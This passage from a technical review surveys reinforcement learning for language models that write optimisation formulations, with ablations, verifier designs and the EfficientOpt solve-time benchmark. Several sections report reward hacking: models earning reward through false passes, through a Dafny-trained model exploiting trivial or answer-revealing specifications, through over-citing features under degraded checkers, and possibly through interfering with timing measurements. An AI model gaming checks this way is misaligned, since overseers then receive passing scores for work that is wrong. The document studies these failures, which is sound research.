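The trained model averaged 62.1% across the five benchmarks, counting each benchmark equally. The untrained model had averaged 37.6% in the voting experiment. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, averaged 61.0%, and the best earlier 7B specialist averaged 55.4%. The scores for DeepSeek-V3 and the specialist come from earlier papers. Chen and colleagues corrected questions and answers in the test sets, mainly in NL4OPT and IndustryOR, so some of SIRL's lead may come from cleaner tests.

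To test the reward, they also trained one model with the first-stage reward throughout and another with the second-stage reward throughout:

| Benchmark (problems) | Two stages | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT (245) | 96.3% | 96.7% | 92.2% |
| MAMO Easy (652) | 90.0% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| MAMO Complex (211) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| IndustryOR (100) | 33.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
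| OptMATH (193) | 29.0% | 26.9% | 31.1% |

The best evidence for the two-stage reward comes from MAMO Complex, where the model trained with it solved about 15 more problems than the model trained with the first-stage reward alone. The differences on the two hardest sets are less certain. On IndustryOR the gap is six problems out of 100, and the standard error of a score near 30% on a set that size is four or five points. On OptMATH, the model trained with only the second-stage reward solved four more problems than the two-stage model.

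That model also lost about ten problems on NL4OPT, which consists mostly of simple linear programs. A bonus that pushes the reward for correct linear programs below the batch average would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation. Without a run using a different bonus of the same size, it can't show whether the listed techniques matter or any extra reward for correct answers would help. The results cover only accuracy and the share of programs that run, not solving times, which appear in the comparison with SAGE, a model trained for efficiency.

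A second ablation tested the KL penalty. SIRL applies it only to the mathematical model and the code, and leaves the reasoning free to move away from the reference. Chen and colleagues call this *partial KL*. They compared it with a penalty on the whole response and with no penalty at all:

| | Partial KL | Full KL | No KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMO Complex: programs that run | 97.2% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
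| MAMO Complex: accuracy | 62.1% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| IndustryOR: programs that run | 96.0% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| IndustryOR: accuracy | 33.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| OptMATH: programs that run | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.5% |
| OptMATH: accuracy | 29.0% | 26.9% | 27.5% |

Without the penalty, many more programs failed to run, even though running code earned a reward of its own. In one example, the model tried to express a set-up cost by putting the condition "production greater than zero" directly into the objective, which Gurobi's Python interface doesn't allow. The models trained with a penalty used a binary variable, which is the usual method.

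On OptMATH, the penalty may also have lowered accuracy among the programs that ran. Of these, 38% were correct without the penalty, 33% with the partial one and 30% with the full one. This fits the argument for leaving the reasoning free of the penalty, although the programs that still ran without it may have been for easier problems.

### Three later reward designs

In Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, the policy doesn't have to get the program right first time. It has up to eight turns, in which it can run code, read the solver's output and revise, before it submits a final program. The reward is simpler than SIRL's:

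- 0.1 if the response contains the tags around a tool result;
- 0.2 if the scorer can extract the final code;
- 1.0 if the code runs and its objective value is within 0.001 of the label.

Whether the code runs earns nothing by itself, because the policy has already been able to see and repair its errors.

The scorer doesn't require the solver to prove that its plan is optimal. With Gurobi, the scorer reads the value of the best plan found so far. On the problem with twenty sites, a solver running formulation A might find the plan worth 200 early on, then reach a time limit with most of its 260,000 relaxations still unsolved. If the code then exits normally, A gets the same reward as B, which needs only one relaxation. The scorer therefore misses some slow formulations that it would catch if it required proof of optimality.

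Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, do require the solver to report an optimal status when the label is a number. They also stop every program after 10 seconds, so a very slow formulation fails, but one that takes nine seconds gets the same reward as one that takes a tenth of a second. Their reward gives up to 1 point for format and 1 for the right answer. The 3,000 labels come from running the reference programs of an existing dataset, not from a vote.

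The table below shows what each scheme awards five responses to the original workshop problem, with 40 hours and the label 630. All five are in the right format, and the PEARL column assumes no tool calls.

| Response | SIRL, stage 1 | SIRL, stage 2 | PEARL | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| No limit on tables (returns 640) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
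| Fractional chairs (returns 630) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Correct, two integer variables | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Correct, six yes-or-no variables for tables | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2 |

The third row is a false pass, and all the schemes give it the full reward. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with missing or extra constraints can earn their reward, but don't estimate how often this happens.

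Guan and colleagues provide the best evidence of which errors this kind of reward removes. Two mathematics graduate students examined 516 responses from before and after training. Errors in the variables, such as a missing whole-number requirement, fell from 6.6% to 0.8%, and implementation errors fell from 10.9% to 7.2%. Errors in the constraints fell only from 18.0% to 16.1%, and errors in the objective hardly changed.

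The size of their overall gain is less clear. They report an average of 60.5% after training, against 42.3% for the untrained model. But in their own test, the untrained model averages 56.6% when it reasons before writing code, which would leave a gain of about 4 points. Their evaluation also accepts any value within 5% of the label, so the workshop formulation with no limit on tables would count as correct, since 640 is only 1.6% above 630. SIRL's evaluation requires a relative error below one in a million, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

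*MURKA* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning at an earlier step, before any code is written. It has three language-model agents. The Extractor lists the problem's sets, parameters, variables, constraints and objective, the Solver turns the list into code in the modelling language AMPL, and the Checker sends failed attempts back to the Solver. Only the Extractor is trained with reinforcement learning, while the Solver learns by imitating solutions from a larger model.

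The Extractor's reward is a weighted sum of four terms for the format, the constraints, the objective and the similarity to a reference list. The constraint term adds reward for a comparison operator and for variables that appear in the extracted list. The similarity term compares the numbers of variables and parameters with those in the reference, and uses a neural network to compare their names. According to the abstract, the reward includes "execution fidelity", but no term in the paper's formula involves running a program. The Extractor thus gets much more graded feedback than SIRL's policy, but only on whether the list looks right, which doesn't guarantee that it leads to the correct optimum.

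In their abstract, Xie and colleagues claim a 5.9% improvement in accuracy over leading baselines. Across all eight benchmarks, they report an accuracy of 68.6% for MURKA and 70.4% for LLMOPT, a system trained on worked examples, though more of MURKA's programs run (97.8% against 92.7%). They sampled the Solver's training problems from 20% of the test set, so MURKA's reported accuracy may be too high unless they left those problems out of the evaluation.

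### SIRL beside the systems of 2026

Lu and colleagues tested the released SIRL model alongside newer systems on eight benchmarks, using cleaned versions of most of them. In the table, the macro average weights each benchmark equally, and the micro average weights each of the 1,677 problems equally. Pyomo is an open-source Python library that can pass a model to many solvers.

| System | MAMO Complex | IndustryOR | OptMATH | Macro | Micro |
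|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL 7B, writing for Gurobi | 79.3% | 35.7% | 27.7% | 66.8% | 82.3% |
| SIRL 7B, writing for Pyomo | 2.7% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 44.5% | 62.9% |
| PEARL 4B, Pyomo | 76.1% | 67.9% | 16.9% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, Pyomo | 53.2% | 64.3% | 30.3% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5, Pyomo | 59.2% | 73.0% | 31.3% | 71.4% | 80.3% |

With Gurobi, the interface it trained on, SIRL solves slightly more of the 1,677 problems than GPT-5, but most of them are fairly standard exercises. On IndustryOR, whose problems come from industrial settings, SIRL solves 15 of 42, about half as many as GPT-5. The general models in the table date from 2025, so SIRL is probably further behind current ones.

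With Pyomo, SIRL's score on MAMO Complex falls from 79.3% to 2.7%. Training on solver outcomes doesn't always make a model depend so heavily on one interface. When Guan and colleagues switched their Gurobi-trained model to OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library, without further training, it scored between 3 and 14 points lower on each benchmark.

The averages in the Pyomo row for SIRL are recalculated from the individual scores, because the averages Lu and colleagues print, 36.8% and 55.3%, don't match those scores. They also print a macro average of 60.1% for the larger 32B version of SIRL, but its eight scores average 68.5%, only about one point below PEARL.

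Lu and colleagues also retrained SIRL to compare it with a version of PEARL. Both started from the same 7B base model, trained on the same 13,800 problems and used Pyomo. PEARL averaged 67.9% and SIRL 57.2%. Computing time and tuning effort were not equal, but the result suggests that practice in running and revising code helped more than SIRL's extra rewards for execution and technique.

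## Wrong models that pass the check

SIRL and the systems after it reward a program whose optimal value matches the label. A formulation can earn that reward while omitting a required constraint, as long as the constraint does not change the optimal value for the data in the problem text.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, give an example. A workshop makes $x$ desks, which earn \$50 each, and $y$ bookshelves, which earn \$30 each. Either product takes one hour of machine time. The workshop has 100 hours and can sell at most 70 bookshelves, so the correct formulation is to maximise $50x + 30y$ subject to

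$$x + y \le 100, \qquad y \le 70, \qquad x, y \ge 0.$$

Desks earn more per hour, so the best plan is 100 desks, worth \$5,000. The limit on bookshelves is not *binding*, meaning that removing it doesn't change the optimum, so a formulation that omits it also returns \$5,000 and gets the full reward. The error appears if bookshelves earn \$60 each. The correct formulation then gives 70 bookshelves and 30 desks, worth \$5,700, while the faulty one gives 100 bookshelves, worth \$6,000.

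The value check does catch many omissions. It caught the missing limit on tables in the first workshop problem because that limit was binding. *Opt-Verifier* describes a common error in warehouse problems, where the language model leaves the opening variable out of the capacity constraints, so closed warehouses can ship goods. In the site problem, the same mistake gives 90 with the site closed, and the check rejects it because the label is 10. If opening the site cost nothing, both formulations would return 90 and the faulty one would pass.

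Training can make false passes, which are faulty outputs that pass the check, more common along with correct outputs. In the site example, the optimal policy raised the pass rate from 40% to 97% without changing the relative probabilities of the passing outputs. If a quarter of the reference model's passes were false, false passes would rise from 10% to 24% of all outputs.

### More data, or a look at the plan

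The simplest stricter check is to solve each formulation on several sets of data. A program can also examine the plan the solver returns, not just its value. The table shows what each check finds in the desk example as the profit on a bookshelf changes.

| Profit per bookshelf | Correct optimum | Optimum without the limit | Value check | Plan check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$30 | \$5,000 | \$5,000 | passes | passes |
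| \$50 | \$5,000 | \$5,000 | passes | fails if the plan has over 70 bookshelves |
| \$60 | \$5,700 | \$6,000 | fails | fails |

At \$50, any mix of 100 items is optimal for the faulty formulation, so whether the plan check catches the error depends on which mix the solver returns. The program should also test the plan against the constraints of a trusted formulation rather than against a stored plan, because a correct formulation could return 100 desks or 50 of each, and an exact comparison would reject one of them.

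Extra data helps only if the missing constraint binds for some of it. Suppose the program keeps the desk profit at \$50 and draws the bookshelf profit at random between \$20 and \$60. The error then appears in a quarter of the draws, so five draws miss it 24% of the time and ten draws miss it about 6% of the time. Ten draws require ten solver runs for each output.

The texts used for training also make extra data hard to supply. In *ORGEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that most evaluations put the problem and its numbers in one prompt, which ties the formulation to one set of data. They separate the two so that a program can fill in new numbers. They also note that a value check is uninformative on data with no feasible solution, and that large problems can take a solver hours or days.

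Wang and colleagues compare formulations without solving them. They turn each filled-in formulation into a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint, and with the coefficients on the edges. Two formulations count as equivalent if their graphs match after reordering. This catches the missing bookshelf limit whatever the profit, because the graph lacks a node. But it also rejects some valid reformulations, as they acknowledge. If the reference solution for the site problem were formulation A, which has a single linking constraint, a reward based on this check would penalise the stronger formulation B because it has ten.

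### Proving that two formulations agree

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal compare the meaning of two formulations with an SMT solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. A language model first proposes which variables correspond. The solver then looks for a plan that one formulation allows and the other forbids, and for two plans that the objectives rank differently. If neither exists, the formulations have the same optimal plans. In the desk example, a plan of 80 bookshelves and no desks shows that the limit is missing, even when bookshelves earn only \$30.

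On its developers' own benchmark, this method correctly classified 149 of 150 pairs of nonlinear formulations. The one error came from an incomplete match between variables. On linear problems, the solver took an average of 0.03 seconds per pair, so the language model accounts for most of the time. However, requiring both formulations to allow exactly the same plans is stricter than most users need, since techniques such as symmetry breaking remove plans on purpose.

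Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, set out to prove that a reformulation is valid for every possible set of data. Their definition of a valid reformulation asks for four maps:

- a parameter map turns data for the original formulation into data for the new one;
- a forward map turns every feasible plan of the original into a feasible plan of the new one;
- a backward map does the reverse, and a computer must be able to calculate it in polynomial time;
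- an objective map relates the objective values of corresponding plans, and must be strictly increasing so that better plans stay better.

For the site formulations A and B, all four maps can leave their inputs unchanged. The proof then needs only the earlier argument that both formulations allow the same plans. That argument works for any number of customers if the 10 in formulation A changes with that number.

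No such maps exist for the desk formulation without the limit. When bookshelves earn \$60 each, its best plan earns \$6,000 and the best correct plan earns \$5,700, so the objective map would have to turn 5,700 into 6,000. But if desks earned \$57 each and bookshelves \$30, both formulations would have an optimum of \$5,700, and the same map would have to leave 5,700 unchanged.

FLARE looks for these maps with an AI agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 5. The agent translates both formulations and the parameter map into the language of the Lean proof checker, then tries to write a proof. FLARE accepts the reformulation only if Lean accepts the proof and the proof contains no gaps or new axioms.

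Robbins and colleagues compared FLARE with less demanding checks on 54 pairs of formulations, 42 of them valid reformulations and 12 not. EquivaMap, an earlier method, has a language model match the variables, then tests on one set of data whether an optimal plan of one formulation is also optimal in the other. FLARE-NL has a language model apply the definition above and give a verdict without a Lean proof.

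| Check | Valid pairs accepted (of 42) | Invalid pairs accepted (of 12) | Time per pair | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same optimal value | 40 | 7 | 2 s | not given |
| EquivaMap | 37 | 5 | 6 s | \$0.03 |
| FLARE-NL | 42 | 0 | 14 s | \$0.05 |
| FLARE | 42 | 0 | 411 s | \$1.18 |

Comparing values let through seven of the twelve invalid pairs. This share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes errors that had already passed checks on single data sets. Some came from EvoCut, a system in which a language model proposes cuts for routing and other problems. Robbins and colleagues found five invalid EvoCut proposals in all. One cut for the travelling salesman problem forbids round trips through three cities that include the first city. With four or more cities this is harmless, since a full tour must visit them all. With exactly three cities, every tour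 is such a trip, so the cut makes the problem infeasible. A random test on larger maps would never find this error.

If the agent mistranslates a formulation into Lean, the proof behind a FLARE certificate may be about a different problem, though a line-by-line human review of the benchmark's 109 formalised formulations found no such case. The Lean proof also leaves out the requirement that the backward map be fast to compute.

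A missing certificate doesn't prove that two formulations differ, because the agent may have failed to find a proof. With the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, accuracy fell to 79.6%. FLARE may also reject a reformulation that removes feasible but suboptimal plans, even though users would get the same answer. A certificate also doesn't show which of two equivalent formulations solves faster, so A and B would still tie.

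Using FLARE as a training reward would require a trusted formulation for every problem, but SIRL's problems come with only a number. Checking eight formulations for each of 10,000 problems would also cost about \$94,000 with FLARE and \$3,800 with FLARE-NL, though checking only the outputs that pass the value check would reduce the cost. FLARE-NL is cheaper, but it is a language model acting as judge, so it brings back the risk that the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. It also depends on a complete problem statement. When the prompt left implicit assumptions for the model to supply, FLARE-NL's accuracy with Opus 5 fell from 100% to 93%.

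### Programs that come with a proof

Some programming languages have a built-in proof checker. In Dafny, the programmer writes a *specification* next to the code. It consists mainly of preconditions, which define the inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the result. Dafny turns these into *proof obligations*, logical statements that must hold if the code meets its specification, and passes them to an SMT solver.

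Take a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The postcondition is $s = n(n+1)/2$, where $s$ is the result. The solver usually can't work out by itself why a loop is correct, so the programmer adds an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout. Here it is $s = i(i+1)/2$, where $i$ is the last number added. Dafny has to prove three things:

- the invariant holds at the start, when $i$ and $s$ are both 0;
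- each round preserves it, since adding $i + 1$ to $i(i+1)/2$ gives $(i+1)(i+2)/2$;
- it implies the postcondition when the loop ends with $i = n$.

Such a proof covers every permitted input, so the choice of test data can't leave an error undetected. But it only shows that the code meets its specification. If the postcondition required only that $s$ not be negative, Dafny would also accept a program that left the last number out of the sum. The verdict would be correct, but the program would be a false pass for the user's intended task.

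Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained a model on Dafny's verdicts. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one SIRL also started from. It trained on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications, with another 265 held back for validation. Each problem got eight samples, and there was no KL penalty. A program earned:

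- 1 if it compiled and Dafny verified it;
- 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not verify it;
- 0 otherwise, or if the model had altered the specification or switched off verification.

The reward rose quickly, but the gains on the training problems eventually stopped carrying over to the others:

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not measured | 0.022 |
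| Step 430 (best validation) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

In the last 70 steps, the training reward rose by about 0.16 while the validation reward fell by about 0.04. Tan reads this as over-optimisation. The fall in validation reward is weak evidence by itself, because the standard error on 265 problems is about 0.03 and step 430 was the best of many checkpoints. The training figures are also noisy because each batch has only 16 problems. Averaged over the whole run, though, the validation reward was still lower than the training reward.

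Even the validation reward doesn't show how many programs verified. The starting value of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% verified, or that 22% compiled and none verified. At the end, the verified share could have been anywhere from 49% to 54%. Tan warns that total reward mixes several kinds of progress. It can rise because more programs have valid syntax or because more satisfy the intended specification. It can also rise because the model has exploited flaws in the tasks or changed the problem being verified in a way that the safeguards missed.

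To find out which had happened, Tan examined the outputs for five validation problems during training. They became short and increasingly alike. Some specifications required so little that a trivial program could satisfy them, and others revealed the answer. This was reward hacking even though the checker worked correctly and Dafny's proofs were valid. Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from such specifications. Where the reward depends on running time, a policy may also learn to interfere with the measurement.

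Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. Training on these raised the validation reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. The training reward also fell, so the decline was not due to overfitting. The drop from the first run's 0.539 doesn't measure hacking, because the new tasks were also harder and used a different output format.

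A later run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had up to four attempts per task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of validation tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. But the model learned little about repairing failed attempts. Of the 90 successful validation attempts that Tan logged, 87 had verified on the first try.

### Treating a failure as better evidence than a pass

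If stricter checks are impractical, training can give less weight to less reliable verdicts. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often passing programs are wrong when the checker uses only public tests. Of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed, 21% were wrong on CodeContests, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO.

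Their method, NOPO, therefore never rewards a pass. It only lowers the probability of failed outputs. For a failed output $y$ in a group of $G$ samples of which $c$ passed, training minimises

$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the push on an output fades as its probability falls below its level in the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, an output at a tenth of its reference probability gets about 18% of the initial push. The factor $c/G$ reduces the push in groups with few passes. It is zero when all the samples fail, because lowering their probability would not show the model what to write instead.

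In the group of eight programs with six passes, NOPO lowers the probability of the two failures at three-quarters strength and leaves the six passes out of the update. Some of the probability taken from the failures can move to false passes. NOPO doesn't reinforce false passes directly, but it has no way of removing them.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many attempts the user can afford. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved with at least one of its attempts:

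| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO, which reinforced every pass, including the false ones, gained 12 points on the first attempt, while NOPO gained 2. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's. So learning from unreliable passes helped GRPO solve more problems on the first attempt, though with 512 attempts it solved fewer than the untrained model.

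The method also assumes that whatever fails the check is wrong, which isn't true of every checker. A correct formulation fails SIRL's check if the vote produced the wrong label, and Dafny can reject a correct program whose invariants are too weak. In mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right.

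Cai and colleagues allow for both kinds of error. Let $\rho_0$ be the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer and $\rho_1$ the probability that it fails a correct one. Their *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde{R}$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

Suppose a checker passes 20% of wrong answers ($\rho_0 = 0.2$) and fails 10% of correct ones ($\rho_1 = 0.1$). The corrected reward is then 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a failure. The average reward is $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 \approx 1$ for a correct answer and $0.2 \times 1.14 - 0.8 \times 0.29 \approx 0$ for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect checker.

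Ordinary GRPO would normalise these values back into the usual advantages, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

Their *forward correction* needs only $\rho_1$. It gives each pass a weight of $\rho_1$ and each failure a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, or +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. On average, a correct answer gets a weight of 0 and a wrong one −0.7. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the weights become 0 and −1, so only failures affect training, as in NOPO. To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

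On mathematics problems, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. But the theory assumes that the checker's errors are random and unrelated to the content of the answer. The missing bookshelf limit breaks this assumption, because the same faulty formulation passes every time on the same data. Under the backward correction, it would earn a reward of 1.14, as much as a correct formulation that passes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that content-dependent errors leave some bias, though their corrections still helped in tests with such errors.

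### Damaging an exact checker on purpose

In most of these experiments, nobody can measure the true quality of every training output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can. The model receives an access policy and a request to use a tool, described by ten features such as the user's role and the target. It has to state whether the policy allows or blocks the request and cite the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter for each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

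They then degraded the checker in seven ways:

- *outcome-only* checks the decision and ignores the reasons;
- *sufficiency* asks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and ignores any extra ones;
- *recall-only* rewards citing the right features, with no deduction for wrong ones;
- *random errors* sometimes misread whether the model cited a feature;
- *coarse categories* treat similar features as the same;
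- *outdated policy* checks against a policy with one rule missing;
- *language-model judge* replaces the program that reads off the cited features.

Each run trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with one checker, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | Its own reward at the end | True score on new policies |
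|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outcome-only | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall-only | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Random errors (15% per feature) | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Coarse categories | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated policy | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The model got a perfect score from the outcome-only checker, but its explanations did not improve. Nearly every sample had the right decision, so most groups had identical rewards and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

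Training with coarse categories, by contrast, gave a true score close to that of exact training. The checker lost some detail but still usually ranked a better explanation above a worse one. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The error rate was 50% for outcome-only, 21% for sufficiency and 3% to 5% for coarse categories. A coarse reward can therefore work well if it gives different scores to the outputs that the model must learn to distinguish.

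The sufficiency and recall-only checkers did lasting damage because they could not penalise the model for citing more features than the decision depended on. The model learned to do this, and its true score fell below its starting value. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. This fits NOPO's premise that false passes are the greater danger, but Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of school mathematics in which random false failures did more harm than random false passes.

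When they repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software and models, the true score was lower than with exact training in all ten runs, and clearly lower in seven. The drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference. All the models were small and the task was to explain access decisions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to programs or formulations.

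## EfficientOpt, a measurement of what correct models cost to solve

Stricter checks can reject more wrong formulations, but correct ones still get the same reward however long they take to solve. The usual benchmarks have problems too small to reveal the difference in solve times. Gurobi needed less than 0.01 seconds per problem on four such benchmarks in the runs that *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured solve times on problems large enough for the difference to show.

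EfficientOpt is a benchmark of 561 tasks that appeared in September 2026. It is based on OptTips, a catalogue of 50 techniques that expert modellers use to make problems easier for a solver, and covers 29 of them. A system of six language-model agents took problems from existing benchmarks, rewrote each one so that a particular technique would help, and wrote two reference programs for the same data. The *ordinary reference* uses a conventional formulation, and the *expert reference* uses the technique. At least two human experts reviewed every task. They rejected ordinary references that had been artificially slowed down, but they didn't require the expert reference to be faster.

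Li and colleagues tested 11 general-purpose language models. Each language model saw the problem text and a description of the data fields, but not the two references or the name of the technique. It wrote a function that builds a Gurobi model, and the test program supplied the data and ran the solver. A program counted as correct if Gurobi reported an optimal solution whose value matched the reference to within one part in a million. This is the familiar value check, so some of the "correct" programs may be false passes.

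### A big-M constraint, loose and tight

OptTips describes each technique on a card. The card for big-M constraints uses a quantity $x$ between 0 and 6 and a yes-or-no variable $z$. If $z = 1$, $x$ may be at most 2. A modeller can write this rule as

$$x \le 2 + 8(1 - z) \qquad \text{or as} \qquad x \le 2 + 4(1 - z).$$

| $z$ | Limit on $x$ with 8 | Limit on $x$ with 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
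| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |

Since $x$ cannot exceed 6, the two versions allow the same plans whenever $z$ is 0 or 1. They differ only in the LP relaxation. At $z = 0.5$, the loose version requires $x \le 6$, which is already guaranteed, while the tight one requires $x \le 4$.

The right constant is $6 - 2 = 4$, calculated from the bounds. A smaller constant would make the formulation incorrect by excluding valid plans. With 3, for example, $x$ could not exceed 5 when $z = 0$.

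### How large the gap is

To compare solver times, Li and colleagues average ratios over tasks. If a language model's program takes $t_i$ seconds on task $i$ and the reference takes $s_i$, the average over $n$ tasks is

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{t_i + 1}{s_i + 1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The added second stops very short times from producing huge ratios. Because every task has the same weight, $R$ is not a ratio of total times. Against the expert reference it ranged from 1.49 to 2.03 across the 11 models, and against the ordinary reference from 0.46 to 0.66. Five of the models show the range:

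| Model | Correct (of 561) | Solver time against ordinary | Solver time against expert | Building and solving against expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 0.46 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 313 | 0.66 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 208 | 0.52 | 1.83 | 1.63 |

Each model is timed only on the tasks it solved correctly, so the rows cover different tasks and small differences between models mean little. Within a row, both solver-time ratios cover the same tasks, and dividing one by the other shows that the ordinary reference took about three times as long as the expert one. Language models therefore already avoid much of the solver time of a conventional formulation, though about two thirds of their correct programs were still slower than the expert's.

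For each model, the slowest tenth of its correct runs took 68% to 76% of its total solver time, while its median run took 23 to 36 seconds. One Qwen 3.6 27B run took almost two hours on a task that the expert reference solved in 15 seconds. But a long run doesn't always mean a poor formulation. Kimi K2.6's slowest run took 4,324 seconds, and the expert reference took 2,905 seconds on the same task.

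A short time limit would not separate the two kinds of slow run. The 10-second limit that Guan and colleagues used in training would have failed more than half of each model's correct programs here, including many with good formulations.

Gurobi reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of the 6,171 programs, but 338 of those solutions had the wrong value because they were optimal for a model that didn't match the problem. Timings of such programs are useless, so Li and colleagues left them out.

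EfficientOpt also used a language model to judge which techniques the programs used. The judge found the intended technique, or an equivalent, in 46% of them and some other technique in 25%. Programs almost always used the intended technique when the task called for auxiliary variables (156 of 165). None of the 627 programs did so for tasks built around Lagrangian relaxation, block decomposition, Benders decomposition or column generation, which are all ways of splitting a large problem into smaller ones. The test format may partly explain this, since it requires a function that returns a single model, and several of these methods need repeated solves.

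### Technology mix: the same optimum from a price

In one task, a company runs many production blocks. Each block divides its activity among ten technologies that differ in value and in labour, and all the blocks share one labour budget $R$. GPT-5.5 wrote the direct model, with a variable $x_{ik}$ for the share of technology $k$ in block $i$:

$$\max \sum_{i,k} v_{ik} x_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_{ik} = 1 \text{ for each } i, \quad \sum_{i,k} r_{ik} x_{ik} \le R, \quad x_{ik} \ge 0,$$

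where $v_{ik}$ is the value and $r_{ik}$ the labour. The expert reference solves the *dual* problem, which looks for a price of labour instead of a plan:

$$\min\; R\lambda + \sum_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \ge v_{ik} - \lambda r_{ik} \text{ for all } i, k, \quad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price per hour and $u_i$ is the most that block $i$ can earn after paying for its labour.

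A case with two blocks, two technologies and six hours of labour shows why the answers agree:

| | Heavy technology | Light technology |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | value 10, 4 hours | value 4, 1 hour |
| Block 2 | value 9, 4 hours | value 6, 1 hour |

If both blocks use the light technology, together they earn 10 and use two hours. Switching block 1 to the heavy technology adds 6 for three more hours, while switching block 2 adds only 3 for three more. The best plan therefore switches block 1 completely and block 2 by one third, which uses all six hours and earns 17. At a price of 1 per hour, block 1 earns $10 - 4 = 6$, block 2 earns 5 with either technology, and the six hours are worth 6, so the total is again 17. A price of 0 gives 19 and a price of 2 gives 18, so 17 is the minimum.

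The real task has 96,000 blocks. The direct model has 960,000 shares to choose, while the dual has 96,001 variables. Gurobi took 1,048 seconds on GPT-5.5's model, about 236 times as long as the 4.44 seconds it took on the expert's. A value check would give both models the full reward.

However, duality alone doesn't explain the factor of 236. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the direct model, with explicit upper limits on the shares, though the other constraints already imply those limits. Building and solving it took 16.18 seconds, against 16.27 for the expert reference. The expert's 4.44 seconds leave out the time to build its model. GPT-5.5's solver time alone is about 64 times the full 16.27 seconds.

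### Department relocation: a weaker way to write a product

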